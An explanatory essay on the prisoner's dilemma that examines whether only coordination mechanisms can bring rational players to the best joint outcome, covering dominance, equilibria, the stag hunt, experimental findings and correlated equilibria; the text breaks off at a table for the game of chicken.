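# Does the prisoner's dilemma show that only coordination mechanisms can produce the best collective outcome?

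## The game and the argument drawn from it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose between two moves. One move gives a player a better result whatever the other player does, yet if both players choose it, both do worse than if neither had. It is a game in the sense used in game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on American military strategy, devised the first version in 1950. Economists, political scientists, biologists and philosophers have since applied it to arms races, pollution, voting, trade and the origin of the state.

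Many people draw a general lesson from the prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if even well-informed, rational people end up with the worse outcome, such people can reach the best joint result only when something coordinates them, such as a contract, a rule with penalties or a government. Whether this lesson follows depends on exactly what the game contains.

### The story and the payoffs

In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells. The prosecutor can convict both on a minor charge but needs a confession for the serious one, and so makes each prisoner the same offer. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves eight years. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves three months and the other serves ten years. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa used these prison terms in their 1957 textbook, and Amadae (2015) reprints them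 in *Prisoners of Reason*. In some versions the lone confessor goes free.

A simple trade with no one to supervise it can be a prisoner's dilemma, even though it involves no crime or prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must decide whether to keep their own cap or hand it over. Bill is better off keeping his cap whether or not Rose gives him hers, and the same goes for Rose, but both prefer a swap to no swap. If each values the cap they own at 1 and the one they want at 3, a swap is worth 3 to each, no swap is worth 1, keeping one's cap and receiving the other is worth 4, and giving one's cap away for nothing is worth 0.

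Game theorists call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". To cooperate is to make the move that is better for both if both make it: staying silent, or handing over the cap. (The prisoners cooperate with each other, and have no interest in helping the police.) To defect is to make the move that is better for each player taken singly. Four letters stand for the four possible payoffs to a player:

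- T, the "temptation", for defecting alone
- R, the "reward", for joint cooperation
- P, the "punishment", for joint defection
- S, the "sucker's payoff", for cooperating alone

Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The standard numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0, where a higher number is better for the player who gets it. In the matrix below, one player (Row) chooses a row and the other (Column) chooses a column. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

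| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

For most purposes only the order of the four numbers matters. Some authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. The standard numbers meet this condition, since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5.

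### Why each player defects

Row does not know what Column will do, but there are only two cases to consider.

1. Suppose Column cooperates. Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so defecting is better.
2. Suppose Column defects. Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so defecting is better again.

Defecting therefore gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. One move dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the others do, so defection dominates cooperation for Row. The matrix is symmetric, so the same two steps show that defection also dominates cooperation for Column.

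Defecting is still the better choice when Row is unsure what Column will do. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is 1 when Row is certain that Column will defect and 2 when Row is certain that Column will cooperate. With these numbers, the more Row trusts Column to cooperate, the more Row expects to gain by defecting.

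An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player gains by changing only their own choice. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch and go from 3 to 5. Neither lopsided outcome is an equilibrium, because the player who cooperated alone could switch and go from 0 to 1. Joint defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches away from it drops from 1 to 0. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may also choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities, and observed that no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy. Cooperation is dominated in the prisoner's dilemma, so joint defection is the only equilibrium even when players can randomise.

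An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Joint defection, the game's only stable outcome, is not Pareto optimal, because both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are all Pareto optimal, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Row compared 5 with 3 and 1 with 0. All four numbers are Row's own payoffs, so Row doesn't need to know what Column wants or whether Column is rational. The philosopher John Tilley shows how unusual this is with a variant in *Accounting for the "Tragedy" in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994). One player has payoffs in the usual order (3, 2, 1, 0), but the other prefers to match, getting 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 1 for cooperating alone and 0 for defecting alone. The matching player has no dominant move and has to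 predict what the other will do. If the matching player knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other is rational, the matching player foresees defection and defects too, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Without that knowledge, the matching player might well cooperate. By Tilley's calculation, defecting has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other defects is above 75 per cent.

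In that variant, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma itself, the bad outcome depends on what one player knows about the other. Tilley nonetheless thinks the puzzle that made the game famous concerns fully informed players, because it is not paradoxical for people to do badly when they cannot tell what the other will do.

### The assumptions built into the game

The game consists of a payoff matrix and a set of assumptions, most of which restrict what the players can do. Tilley notes that authors often leave these assumptions implicit in the anecdote about the prisoners.

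1. *One play.* The players meet once, with no past or future dealings between them. Neither can punish a defection later or earn a good name by cooperating now.
2. *Simultaneous choices.* Both players choose at the same time, or at any rate each chooses without knowing what the other has done.
3. *Independent choices.* Neither player's choice causes, reveals or varies with the other's.
4. *No binding agreement.* The players cannot commit themselves to a move in advance, and nobody stands ready to enforce a promise. Tilley's list also rules out communication.
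5. *Complete payoffs.* The numbers already include everything the players care about.

Two people can choose at the same moment in sealed rooms and still choose alike because they think alike, so simultaneous choices need not be independent. Amadae describes a prisoner who argues that everyone must reason alike in like circumstances, so both prisoners will confess or both will stay silent, and silence is better. Most game theorists reject this argument on the ground that each player's choice is separate from the other's. The dispute is therefore about whether the choices are independent, which their simultaneity does not settle.

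Communication and binding agreement are also different things that are often introduced together. In what Nash called cooperative games, players may communicate and may form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". Two prisoners with a telephone line can communicate but have no one to enforce an agreement. If they cooperated under Nash's rules, we could not tell from the result whether communication or enforcement was the cause.

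The assumption about payoffs causes the most confusion in practice, because the visible stakes, such as years in prison or sums of money, may not be what the players care about. Luce and Raiffa (1954), in *A Survey of the Theory of Games*, warned that a person's utility (the number that measures how much the person prefers an outcome) may differ from the score of the game. Their examples are a poker player who enjoys bluffing for its own sake and an adult who loses to a child on purpose. Similarly, a prisoner who would rather serve a year than betray a friend is not in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the prosecutor makes the same offer.

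Amadae gives an example in which a small change in what the players want changes the game. In the first version of a Cold War arms race, each superpower gets 3 for arming alone, 2 for joint disarmament, 1 for a joint build-up and 0 for disarming alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and arming dominates. If the 3 and the 2 are swapped, each side likes joint disarmament best. Arming no longer dominates, because a country that expects the other to disarm does best by disarming too. Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt or assurance game, and an observer who counted only the missiles could not tell it from the first. Amadae complains that applied work habitually reads payoffs off whatever is easy to measure, and so finds prisoner's dilemmas where the people involved may have been playing something else. This is an objection to careless uses of the model, and the dominance argument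 still holds wherever the payoffs have the order T > R > P > S.

Tilley defines an informed player as one who knows the rules, all the payoffs and what sort of player the other is, and a rational player as one who reasons without error and picks whatever yields the highest payoff given what they expect the other to choose. Luce and Raiffa admitted in 1954 that "rational" is "far from precise" and means different things in different theories. The vagueness matters less in this game, because a player needs little reasoning to see that 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But it does matter whether being rational means choosing this way at all, which some philosophers dispute.

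### Where the game came from

The RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were interested in whether real people would learn to reach the outcome now known as a Nash equilibrium. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game seems to have attracted them because it looked like a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. William Poundstone, who wrote a popular history of the game, reports that both men hoped someone would resolve the dilemma with a better theory. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* includes his conclusion that "the solution never came".

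The story about prisoners came a little later, in May 1950, when the mathematician Albert Tucker made it up to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. He did not publish his handout for the talk at the time, and citations to it became so muddled that the economist Eric Rasmusen, who was writing a textbook in the 1980s, wrote to Tucker about them. Rasmusen (2005) gives the handout's title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" apparently first appeared in print in Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), which, according to *This Week's Citation Classic*, was the basic primer in the subject for at least two decades.

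Others found the same structure independently or nearly so. The second of six small examples in Nash's 1951 paper is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10, though Nash gave it no special comment. Raiffa was working on the game in 1950 as a graduate student at Michigan. Half a century later he told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that he had been intrigued that "two wise players do worse than two dumb players". He said that each player should still choose the dominant move in a single play, and he attributed the anomaly to the structure of the game.

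### The argument under examination

Raiffa's position leads naturally to a further thought. If the players are choosing correctly and the structure is at fault, then the remedy has to come from a change in the structure. Raiffa said as much of the repeated version of the game, where players who could talk beforehand and make binding agreements would agree to cooperate every time. Spelled out in full, the argument runs as follows:

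1. Rational, informed players of the prisoner's dilemma defect.
2. When both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.
3. Neither player can escape this by choosing better alone.
4. Therefore only a coordination mechanism can bring rational, informed players to the better result.

A coordination mechanism here means any arrangement added to a game to help the players reach a better joint outcome. The argument has long been used outside game theory. The law professor Picker, in a passage that appears in *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), wrote that people often see the dilemma as "one of the main theoretical justifications for government intrusion into private decisionmaking". According to *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes had in effect already proposed the remedy, an authority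 whose punishments change the payoffs; the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued similarly about shared pastures and fisheries in 1968.

The first three steps rest on the results above. Step 1 follows from dominance, provided that rational players never choose a dominated move. Step 2 is the inequality R > P. Step 3 restates that joint defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation while the other's move is held fixed goes from 1 to 0. This step depends on holding the other's move fixed, which comes from the assumption that the players choose independently.

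Steps 1 to 3 describe one precisely defined game, but the conclusion, step 4, is about everything that could lead to a better result. It therefore needs the further assumption that only coordination mechanisms could do so. How plausible that assumption is depends on how the conclusion is read, and there are at least three ways to read it.

On one reading, the players lack a signal, meaning a mechanism that only recommends or informs and leaves every player free to ignore it. Examples include a traffic light with no police to enforce it, a mediator who advises both prisoners to stay silent, and a promise that nobody will enforce. If the conclusion is about signals, the players' problem is a lack of guidance or reassurance, and a trusted announcement should solve it.

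On a stricter reading, only a binding device can produce the best collective outcome. Such a device changes the payoffs or removes options, such as a contract that a court will uphold, a fine for defectors, or a delegate whose instructions the player cannot revoke. Hobbes needs this reading, since advice from a sovereign who could not punish would leave the payoffs unchanged. This reading also has the most political consequence, because someone must have the power to write the contract and collect the fine.

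On the loosest reading, the conclusion is only that the game must change in some way for the players to do better. Playing the same partner again would count, as would caring about the partner or being so similar that both tend to choose alike. This conclusion is much easier to defend, because anyone who accepts that rational players defect in the game as defined has already accepted that a different result needs a different game or different players. But it stretches the word "mechanism" a good deal, since affection for an accomplice is not an arrangement that anybody adds. It also doesn't show that people need courts or governments.

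Because the readings differ over what has to change, it helps to ask which assumption a proposed remedy relaxes. A fine relaxes the assumption that players can't make binding agreements, or, on another description, changes the payoffs. A second meeting relaxes the assumption that the game is played only once. If two players think alike, their choices may not be independent, even though nobody has added anything to the game. A proposal that keeps every assumption and leaves the players as rational as before has to explain where the two-line dominance argument fails.

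## What full information can and cannot repair

The mildest remedy is to give the players more information, since this adds no contract, referee or second meeting. Better information would prevent the bad outcomes that often occur because one person misjudged the other, but it makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

Information is useful to a person making a choice only if it could change the choice. Suppose Row thinks Column is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Row defects and expects 3 points on average (half of 5 plus half of 1). If Row could see Column's move before choosing, Row would defect either way, and so would still expect 3 points on average. Learning about Column's payoffs, character or rationality wouldn't help either, because Row could use such facts only to predict Column's move.

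### Which payoffs condemn informed players?

Tilley asked which feature of the payoffs is both necessary and sufficient for what he calls the "tragedy", in which rational players who know everything relevant reach a result that both like less than another available one. He was testing the tempting idea that this happens because both players have a dominant move.

The tragedy occurs when both players have dominant moves that lead to a jointly worse result, but Tilley's game with a matching player shows that it can also occur when they don't both have dominant moves. The other player, called ordinary here, has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The matching player's payoff comes first in each cell.

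| | Ordinary player cooperates | Ordinary player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching player cooperates** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Matching player defects** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Only the ordinary player has a dominant move, but both players still defect when informed. They get 2 and 1, although they would have gotten 3 and 2 if both had cooperated.

If the matching player knew nothing about the ordinary player and cooperated, the matching player would get 1 and the ordinary player would get 3. If the matching player learns the truth, it does one point better and the ordinary player does two points worse, but they still don't both cooperate.

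The same game also refutes another answer, that the tragedy occurs when caution leads both players to the bad result. A cautious player picks the move whose worst case is least bad. The matching player would therefore cooperate (at worst 1, against 0 for defecting), and the ordinary player would defect. Caution would lead them to the 1, 3 cell instead of the bad result, and the ordinary player would get the best result in the game.

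A third answer is that the game has only one equilibrium, and both players prefer some other outcome to it. Tilley's counterexample gives one player an extra move that is exactly as good for that player as defecting when the other player defects. The game then has two equilibria, both worse for both players than joint cooperation, and the player with the extra move picks between them arbitrarily. Since the number of equilibria doesn't matter, Tilley next considers whether the tragedy occurs whenever *every* equilibrium is worse for both players than some other outcome.

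### Equilibria that survive a slip

That answer is nearly right, but Tilley finds games that have a good equilibrium which rational players will not reach. Suppose the payoff for defecting alone in the prisoner's dilemma is cut until it equals the payoff for joint cooperation. In the standard numbers, T falls from 5 to 3, while R stays at 3, P at 1 and S at 0. Joint cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting still gets 3. Joint defection is also an equilibrium, but both players prefer joint cooperation. Many writers assume that rational players faced with several equilibria will settle on one that is best for everybody, which would remove the problem here.

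Tilley objects that people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen to do. He tells of a man he knew in military service who chose the artillery over the infantry but, without noticing, said "infantry", and soon received written orders for the infantry. Perfect reasoning doesn't prevent such slips, so a rational player who knows that the other player is human has to allow for them.

Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate but allows a tiny probability ε that Column defects by accident. Then:

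- cooperating pays Row 3(1 − ε) + 0ε = 3 − 3ε
- defecting pays Row 3(1 − ε) + 1ε = 3 − 2ε

Defecting is better by ε for any ε above zero. Column can reason in the same way, so joint cooperation breaks down. Joint defection does not, because if Row expects Column to defect but allows a probability ε of accidental cooperation, defecting yields (1 − ε) + 3ε and cooperating yields only 3ε.

An equilibrium that passes this test is called a trembling-hand equilibrium, a concept the economist Reinhard Selten developed in 1975. Tilley concludes that the tragedy occurs in exactly those games where rational players can settle on a choice and every trembling-hand equilibrium is worse for both players than some other outcome. He offers this conclusion tentatively, because game theorists have proposed many ways to narrow down the equilibria that rational players could reach. The economist Roger Myerson,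 for example, proposed a rival test based on the assumption that people make a mistake less often when it would harm them more. Tilley doubts this assumption because, he reports, he cuts himself as often with sharp knives as with blunt ones. The dispute does not affect the game with T cut to 3, because every equilibrium that passes Myerson's test also passes Selten's.

The argument depends on treating the players as human beings. Players who never made mistakes and were certain of each other would have no reason either to leave joint cooperation or to stay there, because each would get 3 from either move.

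Tilley concludes that a minor change in preferences can't get the players out of their predicament. This is true of the change he examines, which produces a tie, but not of a very slightly larger one. If T falls to 2.9, a player who expects cooperation strictly prefers to cooperate, and continues to do so unless the chance of a slip exceeds 1 in 11. Joint cooperation is then a trembling-hand equilibrium, and by Tilley's own criterion the tragedy is over. Joint defection is also still an equilibrium, and each player has to be at least 91 per cent sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile, but information can solve that problem.

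### Hume's farmers

So far both players have chosen at the same time. If the second player can see what the first has done, he can reward cooperation, but the first may still not expect him to. The philosopher David Hume described such a case in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours grow corn, and one field ripens today and the other tomorrow. Each farmer would gain from the other's help. But the farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow expects no gratitude for helping today, so he does not help. The next day his neighbour does not help him either, and in Hume's words "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

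With the standard payoffs, the farmers' reasoning runs backwards from the last move.

1. Suppose the first farmer has helped. The second farmer gets 3 for helping in return and 5 for staying at home, and so stays at home. The first farmer gets 0.
2. Suppose the first farmer has not helped. The second farmer gets 0 for helping and 1 for staying at home, and again stays at home. The first farmer gets 1.
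3. The first farmer foresees both cases, prefers 1 to 0, and does not help.

The second farmer now knows the first farmer's move but makes no use of that information. Moving in sequence does change the game in one respect, which we can see by listing the second farmer's possible plans. The second farmer can always cooperate, always defect, imitate the first farmer's move, or do the opposite. The first farmer's payoff comes first in each cell.

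| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First farmer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First farmer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

The first farmer no longer has a dominant move, because against a neighbour who imitates, cooperating gives a payoff of 3 and defecting gives 1. If the first farmer could count on imitation, both would bring in their harvests. But if the first farmer cooperates, the second can raise their own payoff from 3 to 5 by switching from imitating to always defecting. In the only equilibrium, the first farmer defects and the second always defects.

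The first farmer is right to distrust the neighbour, and knowing more about the neighbour would only confirm that distrust. Hume blamed a lack of confidence, but the first farmer needs a neighbour who will still want to help tomorrow, or will have to. Hume tells the story while explaining why people invented promises, according to Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023).

Moving in sequence does produce cooperation in Tilley's game with the matching player, provided that the ordinary player goes first. If the ordinary player cooperates, the matching player sees this and cooperates too, which gives the ordinary player 2. If the ordinary player defects, so does the matching player, and the ordinary player gets 1. The ordinary player therefore cooperates, even though defecting was dominant when the two chose at the same time. A matching player who goes first knows that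 the ordinary player will defect regardless, so both defect. Tilley mentions in a note that the order matters. It matters because seeing the first move helps only if the second player's choice depends on it.

### When assurance is enough

In the stag hunt, information is useful to both players. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) takes the story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who describes deer hunters who must all keep to their posts, though any of them will run off after a hare that comes within reach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. "Cooperate" here means hunting the stag, so R = 4, T = 3, P = 3 and S = 0. R is larger than T, as in the arms race where each side likes joint disarmament best, so nobody gains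 by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag.

Joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, and a hunter's best move depends on what the other hunter will do. If the chance that the other hunts the stag is q, hunting the stag yields 4q on average and hunting hare yields 3. The stag is the better choice only if q is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what to expect and treats both moves as equally likely should therefore hunt hare, and two such hunters each get 3 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call hunting hare risk-dominant in this game.

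A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare and get 3. If the hunter could see the other's choice first, the average payoff would rise to 3.5, because half the time the hunter would join the stag hunt and get 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, seeing the other player's choice first would not raise a player's payoff.

Each hunter needs to know what the other will do. Knowing each other's payoffs and rationality isn't enough, since a rational hunter who expects the other to hunt hare will hunt hare too, and may expect this because the other expects the same of him. But the Encyclopedia observes that if one hunter moves first in full view of the other, rational hunters should have no difficulty hunting the stag together. The second hunter will follow the first to the stag, and the first, knowing this, will go after it.

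Skyrms (2003), in a book also called *The Stag Hunt*, points out that Hume has an example of this kind too. Two men in a boat each have an oar. If both row, each gets the best result, and if one doesn't row, it makes no difference whether the other does. Hume remarks that they row together without having promised each other anything. The rowers are as selfish as the farmers, but a rower who sees his companion pulling has no reason to stop.

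### The voting game

In a larger group, information can create a good equilibrium where there seemed to be none. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes 25 people who support the same proposal, which passes if 13 of them vote. Voting is a nuisance, so each supporter would most like to stay at home and win (T), then to vote and win (R), then to stay at home and lose (P), and would least like to vote and lose (S).

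| | Fewer than 12 others vote | Exactly 12 others vote | More than 12 others vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote (cooperate)** | S | R | R |
| **Stay at home (defect)** | P | P | T |

Staying at home is better in the left and right columns but worse in the middle one, where a supporter's own vote decides the result, so defection does not dominate. Everybody staying at home is one kind of equilibrium, because nobody gains by voting alone. The other kind has exactly 13 voters. If one of them dropped out, the proposal would fail and that person would go from R to P. A supporter at home who went to vote would go from T to R. This outcome is Pareto optimal, and it is better than all 25 voting because 12 people are spared the trouble.

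The players need a great deal of information to reach one of these equilibria. Any 13 of the 25 can be the supporters, so there are more than five million such equilibria, and each supporter has to know how all the others will vote. The Encyclopedia notes that it is odd to suppose people know one another's choices while they are still choosing.

With less information, whether voting is worthwhile depends on the chance of casting the deciding vote. Suppose a supporter values winning at b and avoiding the trouble of voting at c. Voting is then worthwhile if the chance that exactly 12 others vote is greater than c/b. If each of the 24 others votes with probability one half, that chance is about 16 per cent, so voting is worthwhile whenever c is less than 16 per cent of b. If each votes with probability 90 per cent or 10 per cent, the chance is less than one in a million. A supporter who expects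 almost everyone or almost nobody to vote therefore stays at home. When people know very little about the others, the Encyclopedia's curves for voting and not voting no longer cross, and defection dominates again.

A small group whose members know each other well might get exactly the votes or volunteers it needs. Large groups of strangers can rarely know enough to do this, so the efficient equilibrium is of little use to them.

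### What people do when they know

People in experiments do not always follow the reasoning above, and information affects them in a way the theory does not predict. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied this in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their subjects played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and believed they faced a different student each time. In some games, the experimenters told subjects nothing about the other player's move. In others, they told subjects what the other player had already chosen. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, they explained this by saying that the subjects had been randomly selected for a "bonus" group entitled to know.

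Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, give the rates of defection, from which the rates of cooperation follow:

| What subjects knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

The two informed groups behaved much as the dominance argument predicts. Oddly, subjects who did not know the other's move cooperated more than twice as often as those who knew that the other had cooperated, so even favorable information reduced cooperation.

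Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. It seems to conflict with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that a person who would choose an option whether or not some event occurred should choose it even without knowing whether the event occurred. Row's reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma applies this principle.

Other researchers have found the effect again, though not always. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found it after asking people what they expected others to do, whereas Shafir and Tversky had told them what others did. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect with a Drift Diffusion Model*, by Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), 72 students each played 150 rounds, unaware that their opponents were fictitious. They cooperated in about 20 per cent of rounds when told the opponent had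 defected, 30 per cent when told the opponent had cooperated, and 36 per cent when told nothing. The gap between the last two was about 6 points, compared with 21 in the original experiment. A table in *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) includes some experiments that found no violation of that principle.

Shafir and Tversky argued that people who are uncertain often don't work through each possibility in turn, so many subjects who didn't know the other player's move never saw that defecting was better whatever the other player did. Croson's results fit this explanation, because the effect also appeared in a game that was not a dilemma, where there was no cooperation to explain.

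They also discussed what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence something it cannot, without quite believing that it can. A subject might cooperate as though this would make the other player cooperate too. *An illusion of control modulates the reluctance to tempt fate* describes an experiment that provides some evidence for this. Subjects cooperated more when the other player had not yet chosen than when the other player had already made a choice unknown to them, although in neither case could the other player learn what the subject had chosen.

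Xin and colleagues examined whether goodwill played a part. They modelled each decision as evidence building up from a starting point until it reaches a threshold, and used choices and response times to estimate each student's starting point and the speed of the build-up. The starting point represents an intuitive leaning towards cooperating or defecting, and the speed represents a deliberate preference. The leaning towards cooperation was about the same with no news as with good news, and lower after bad news. The deliberate preference for defecting was weaker with no news than with either kind of news. So good news seems to have strengthened the students' deliberate preference for defecting without changing their goodwill.

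Nasu and Maruyama question whether the results break any law of probability. The usual argument assumes that an uninformed subject is certain either that the other will cooperate or that the other will defect, and so behaves like a subject in one of the two informed groups. If many people have expectations in between, and such people cooperate more often, the figures are consistent with ordinary probability theory. But Nasu and Maruyama prove that their model can fit any three rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, so its good fit is no evidence that people think this way. The model also doesn't explain why anyone cooperates, since defecting pays more whatever a player expects.

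The uninformed subjects did better as a group because they did not work out that defecting was the better choice for each individual. With the standard payoffs, two players who each independently cooperate 37 per cent of the time average just under 2 points each, while two players who always defect get 1 each. Either player could have scored higher still by defecting, and most would have defected if told the other's move.

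## Signals, promises and the question of which outcome is best

The claim that only coordination mechanisms can produce the best collective outcome assumes there is one best outcome. Joint cooperation is the obvious candidate, but Pareto optimality alone doesn't identify it as the best, because the two outcomes in which only one player defects are also Pareto optimal. The lone defector would lose 2 points if either of those outcomes were replaced by joint cooperation.

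### Which outcome is best?

People who call joint cooperation the best outcome often mean that it has the largest total payoff. The players get 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if both defect. Joint cooperation has the largest total whenever 2R > T + S.

Adding the two players' payoffs makes sense only if one player's points are worth the same as the other's. The prisoner's dilemma does not require this, since each player compares only their own payoffs. Suppose we multiply Row's payoffs by ten, to 50, 30, 10 and 0, and leave Column's at 5, 3, 1 and 0. Row's preferences do not change, but the largest total is now 50, when Row defects alone, against 33 for joint cooperation. For this reason, *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review of experiments on such games by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, defines a dilemma by comparing each person's payoffs only with that person's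 other payoffs. Dawes gives the example of a pollution alert, where it is hard to weigh the convenience of driving against the harm to a cyclist who breathes the exhaust.

A less demanding standard requires only that both players prefer the outcome to the one they would otherwise reach. Of the four outcomes, only joint cooperation is better for both than joint defection, so we can identify it without adding up their payoffs. But if the players can use chance to decide who does what, more than one result meets the standard.

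### A dilemma where cooperating is second best

Narahari (2012), in *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium*, uses a version of the game with T = 6, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are in the usual order, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Yet both players can do better than joint cooperation. Suppose each privately rolls a die and cooperates with probability p. Each then expects

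2p² + 6p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 4p − 3p²

which is largest when p is 2/3. The players then both cooperate four times in nine, both defect once in nine, and otherwise one exploits the other. Each expects 7/3, compared with 2 for joint cooperation.

They can do better still by tossing a fair coin to decide who defects and who cooperates. Each then has an expected payoff of 3, half of 6. Private dice can't achieve this, because the players would sometimes both make the same move. They need a coin that both can see, or someone who tells each of them the result.

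The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a prisoner's dilemma pure if joint cooperation is Pareto optimal even when players may randomise independently, and impure otherwise. In a symmetric game, suppose both players cooperate but each has the same tiny probability of defecting. A player gains T − R by defecting alone and loses R − S when only the other defects, and these outcomes are equally likely. Both players therefore gain on average if T − R is greater than R − S, or equivalently if T + S is greater than 2R. The game is pure if R is at least the average of T and S.

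When the two players have different payoffs, the game is pure if

(T_r − R_r)(T_c − R_c) ≤ (R_r − S_r)(R_c − S_c)

where r stands for Row and c for Column. The left side multiplies what each would gain by exploiting the other, and the right side multiplies what each would lose by being exploited. The standard game is pure, since 4 is less than 9, and Narahari's game is impure, since 16 is greater than 4. Unlike a total, this test gives the same answer if we multiply Row's payoffs by ten, because both sides become ten times larger.

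Bill and Rose's exchange of caps is a pure dilemma, as is any swap of that form. The Encyclopedia shows that in such a swap R + P always equals T + S, and since R is greater than P, R must be greater than the average of T and S. An impure dilemma is more like a chore that one person can nearly finish alone. In Narahari's game, a player who cooperates when the other is already cooperating gives up 4 points and adds only 2 to the other's score.

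Even in Narahari's game, Pareto optimality and mutual gain leave many candidates for the best outcome. Either player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, so neither would agree to less. A fair coin gives each player 3 on average, while a coin weighted five to one in Row's favour gives Row 5 and Column 1. Both results are Pareto optimal, as is every division in between. Anyone who claims that a mechanism will lead the players to *the* best outcome must explain how it selects one of these. Symmetry or fairness would favour the even split, but those are standards beyond Pareto optimality and mutual gain.

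Narahari's players sign a contract that commits them to the result of a coin toss. They need the contract because the player who has to cooperate gets 0 but would get 1 by defecting.

### What a mediator can recommend

Without the contract, the coin is only a signal, which either player can ignore. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a way to work out how much such signals can achieve. Suppose a trusted mediator picks a pair of moves at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only their own move. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying, provided that the other obeys.

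Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the mediator can always make some recommendation that neither player gains by disobeying. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, that recommendation can never be to cooperate. Let a be the probability that the mediator tells both players to cooperate, and b the probability that it tells Row to cooperate and Column to defect.

1. When told to cooperate, Row obeys only if aR + bS is at least aT + bP.
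2. T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so this is possible only if a and b are both zero.

The same two lines apply to Column, which leaves only joint defection. *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell* (Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev, 2017) lists all the symmetric correlated equilibria of symmetric games with two players and two moves, and includes this result as one case. The mediator's honesty, skill and choice of probabilities make no difference. Row can ignore the mediator for the same reason that Row can ignore information about Column.

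There is an exception when T exactly equals R, as in the game where Tilley worried about slips. A mediator can then tell both players to cooperate, since neither gains by disobeying. But this works only if the mediator never makes mistakes. In *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, Huang, Kline and Man (2025) prove that an equilibrium that survives occasional wrong recommendations from the mediator never includes a weakly dominated move, meaning one that is never better than some other move and sometimes worse. Cooperation is such a move when T equals R, so the mediator's mistakes rule it out, just as the players' own slips do.

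### Chicken

A mediator can help when a player's best move depends on what the other does. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or drive straight on (defect). Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. Amir and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
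| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

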